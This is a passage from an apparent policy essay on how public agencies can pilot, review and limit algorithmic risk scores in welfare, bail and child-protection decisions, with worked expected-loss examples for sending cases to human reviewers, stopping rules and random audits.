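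### Whether to build, and how to pilot

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to drop Smart Check. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city removed some variables in response, including age, but went ahead. The council's objection would have applied even to an accurate and unbiased model, so a pilot could not have resolved it.

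An agency can ask what else the money could buy before it writes any code. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing whether Amsterdam could have hired more people for personal contact with residents. The comparison is sensible, but nobody has tested whether agencies that make it do less harm.

If an agency builds a tool, it can randomly choose the cases in which officials see the output, as the child protection trial did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* requires that, in bail trials of this kind, the defendant not know whether the judge saw a recommendation. If a judge tells a defendant that the tool predicts he will flee, the remark itself could change how he behaves. Officials may also learn from the scores they see and apply those lessons to cases where they don't see them, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Assigning whole offices at random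 would reduce that problem, but the agency would need many offices.

### Must the machine be better than a person?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that, with some exceptions, agencies should not use algorithmic tools in high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. Amsterdam never established that its model was better than its caseworkers, which would count against using it by this standard.

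Their reason is that supervisors stop watching a machine that is usually right and so miss its remaining errors. Once a machine makes far fewer mistakes than a skilled person, the supervisor's inattention does little harm. For machines that are not yet that accurate, they suggest splitting a decision into parts and giving the machine only the parts it does better than people. At a border, software might verify passports while officers question travellers.

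They make an exception for tools that draw on information officials lack and are imperfect enough to keep officials alert. Their clearest example is the risk score that predicts reoffending. They urge great caution even with these scores, because officials may relax as the scores improve.

The Detroit arrest counts against this exception, because detectives acted on a match from a face-search system that was nearly always wrong. Poor reliability does not keep officials alert if they don't know about it or have nothing else to check.

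The main rule is also hard to apply. In bail decisions, no one can fully observe whether the machine is better, because no one sees what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). A court must also decide whether "better" means better than the average judge or the best one, and how to weigh a needless detention against a crime. A machine that makes fewer errors overall may still make more of them about one group, or make them all at once.

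A strict version of the rule would also exclude useful tools. No one showed that the Colorado score alone was better than social workers, but children seem to have been safer when workers could see it. The rule therefore makes most sense where the machine would replace a person's judgement. Where an official will still make the decision, the agency should test whether she decides better with the tool.

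### Which cases should go to a human?

A system can handle some cases itself and send the rest to an official. The agency should send a case to a human when the human's expected loss, including the cost of the review, is lower than the machine's. Let p, C_FP and C_FN mean the same as in the threshold rule. Let r be the chance that the machine's choice is wrong and C the cost of that particular mistake. Let c be the cost of a review and a the share of cases that the human gets right. The agency should send the case to a human when

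r × C > c + (1 − a) × (p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_FP).

The earlier claimant is 95% likely to be overpaid, and the losses are again 9 for a wrongly stopped payment, 1 for a missed overpayment and 0.2 for a review. The machine would stop the claimant's payment, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9) = 0.34, so the case should go to the reviewer. If the reviewer were right less than about 82% of the time, leaving the decision to the machine would have the lower expected loss.

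The rule fails if the estimates are poor. Suppose the machine puts another claimant's probability at 99%, but only 85% of people with that score are overpaid. The agency would calculate a loss of 0.09 for the machine and 0.31 for the human, and let the machine stop the payment. The true losses are 1.35 and 0.42. Overconfidence thus keeps the machine from referring cases that the reviewer should decide. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies one model passing cases to another, shows that the penalty for a wrong referral decision grows with the gap between the two models' chances of error.

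Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a rule for sending predictions to a human reviewer, using a model that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. They gave a missed warm day a weight of 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction that the river is safe should go to a human when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a warning when it has more than a 33% chance. A county that thinks a missed case of abuse is far worse than an unnecessary visit should likewise have people check many of the reports that the machine would set aside, as well as the ones it flags.

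The river study also shows how hard it is to predict a model's errors. A more elaborate method ranked the errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but it led to more reviews and a higher cost (0.567 against 0.416 a day). When Yu and colleagues applied the system to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar data sent every case to a human. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. No agency has such reviewers, so an agency that moves a model to a new region may have to choose between unreliable scores and a backlog.

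The formula also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate whichever cases she receives. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar assumption with 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients in short case reports. On the conditions studied, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. When those predictions were withheld and the clinicians were told that the decision was left to them, their accuracy partly recovered. But they failed to treat patients who needed treatment more often than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed in advance that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient.

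A hotline worker might similarly take a missing score as reassurance. In another user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever kind of case made up most of their workload. If the same happens in benefits reviews, a reviewer who sees mostly innocent claimants may get worse at recognising them. An agency could limit both problems by mixing referred cases with randomly selected ones and not telling reviewers which are which.

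### Getting the reviewer to look

Officials can record their own judgement before they see the score. In a 2021 online experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, including one in which they answered before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. An agency that adopts this step should therefore expect officials to look for ways around it, such as entering the same first answer every time.

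Recording officials' first judgements also lets the agency see whether they change their minds for better or worse. It does not help people whose cases the system never selects, and it helps little when a machine has already summarised the file.

Checking source documents can catch errors in the score or summary. It did so in the Home Office's asylum pilot and in the child benefit cases, although neither shows how many errors the checks missed. For the asylum-seeking teacher, the easiest check would have been to ask her about the conflicting dates, which she could have explained in a sentence, before refusing her claim.

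Planted test cases are files with a known error that an agency mixes into a reviewer's normal work. Airport security software similarly inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In a 2007 study, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Caseworkers read files instead of scanning pictures, so the size of the benefit may differ.

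Planted cases also measure how well review works. If an agency plants five a day for 20 working days and a reviewer catches 60 of the 100, her true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors must include omissions as well as obviously invented facts, and the agency has to withdraw the planted files before any letter goes out.

### Holding, sampling and stopping

After a decision, an agency can delay the harmful step until it has heard any challenge. The child benefit suspensions suggest that this can cost little. If each ineligible parent had two children, paying them all for another eight weeks while they answered would have cost roughly £3.3 million, or about 6% of what HMRC expects to save. Eligible families would have kept receiving their benefit during those weeks.

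This works only if people know about the decision, so before acting, the agency should confirm that the person has received it. If waiting is dangerous, the agency can take a reversible step first.

Agencies need a separate check for errors among people the system didn't flag. Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and 300 of those flags are right. If the agency examines only flagged claims, it will find that 60% of flags are right whether the other 9,500 claims include 100 faulty ones or 1,000. The system misses 25% of all faulty claims in the first case and 77% in the second. A random sample of 500 unflagged claims would be enough to tell the two cases apart, since it would contain about five faulty claims in the first and 53 in the second.

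According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, staff using Smart Check could still refer an unflagged application to investigators. But they would refer the ones that looked suspicious, so their referrals couldn't replace a random sample. In pretrial detention, by contrast, the hidden errors are among the people in jail. Testing a random sample of them would mean releasing some high-risk defendants, which few courts would accept.

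A stopping rule, set before launch, specifies the error rate at which a system must pause. Suppose an agency tolerates wrongful stops in 5% of cases and agrees to pause the system if it finds ten or more in the first 100 cases. This rule would pause a system with a true error rate of 5% about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% about 94% of the time. HMRC had no such limit in force, and it kept opening enquiries after it knew something was wrong.

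Early results can mislead, as they did at HMRC, because innocent parents answered first. The rule should therefore pause new cases while the agency collects the missing answers, rather than end the programme automatically. For rare and severe errors, such as deporting someone to torture, the agency can't wait for even one case, so it has to count near misses, meaning errors that someone caught before the final step.

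Amsterdam had a condition of this kind, but it was impossible to meet. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped Smart Check because it couldn't prevent unintended discrimination "with certainty". No sample provides certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed the same test. A numerical limit for both the staff and the model would have been more useful.

### Is it safe to use a score to offer help?

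Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The idea is attractive because someone the algorithm identified by mistake might only receive an unnecessary letter, which they could ignore, whereas a fraud flag can bring an investigator to their door.

Offering help is safe only when the help is plentiful and voluntary. Suppose a city has 100 housing places for 400 homeless households, and 100 of those households can't recover without one. If the city allocates places using a score that identifies only 60 of those 100, the other 40 places go to households that would have managed without them. Each of these 40 false positives creates a false negative, because a household that needed the place stays in a shelter.

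Human discretion can correct some of these errors, but it has limits too. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. It reconstructed a standard assignment rule from past data and examined when caseworkers departed from it. When places in one type of housing had recently become free, departures shifted towards that type. Departures were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain this calendar pattern, but a household's chance of an exception may still depend on the day it arrives.

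An offer of help can also lead to a sanction. A worker who visits to offer support may see something that leads to a child's removal, and a later government can use a list of struggling families to look for fraud. An agency that wants the benefits of offering help should therefore ensure that refusal has no consequences and bar enforcement staff from using the score.

A risk score adds little when help is very cheap. If a court reminder costs 2% as much as a missed court date, then under the threshold rule, anyone with more than about a 2% chance of missing court should get one. Reminding everyone is simpler and leaves nobody out.

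### What the safeguards cost

Every check takes staff time and may delay help. In the earlier example, a county has 10,000 reports about children, 200 of whom will come to serious harm. Suppose the harm would occur evenly over the next 100 days and a visit would prevent it. If a safeguard delays every visit by two days, about four more children will be seriously harmed before anyone arrives. If it also takes 15 minutes per report, it will use 2,500 hours, which is more than a year and a half of one worker's time.

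The county can avoid most of this by saving its slowest checks for the steps that are hardest to undo. If it proposes 150 removals a year, examining each one for ten hours would take 1,500 hours in total and would not delay any first visits. In an emergency, it would have to remove the child first and examine the case in the following days, before she has settled with strangers.
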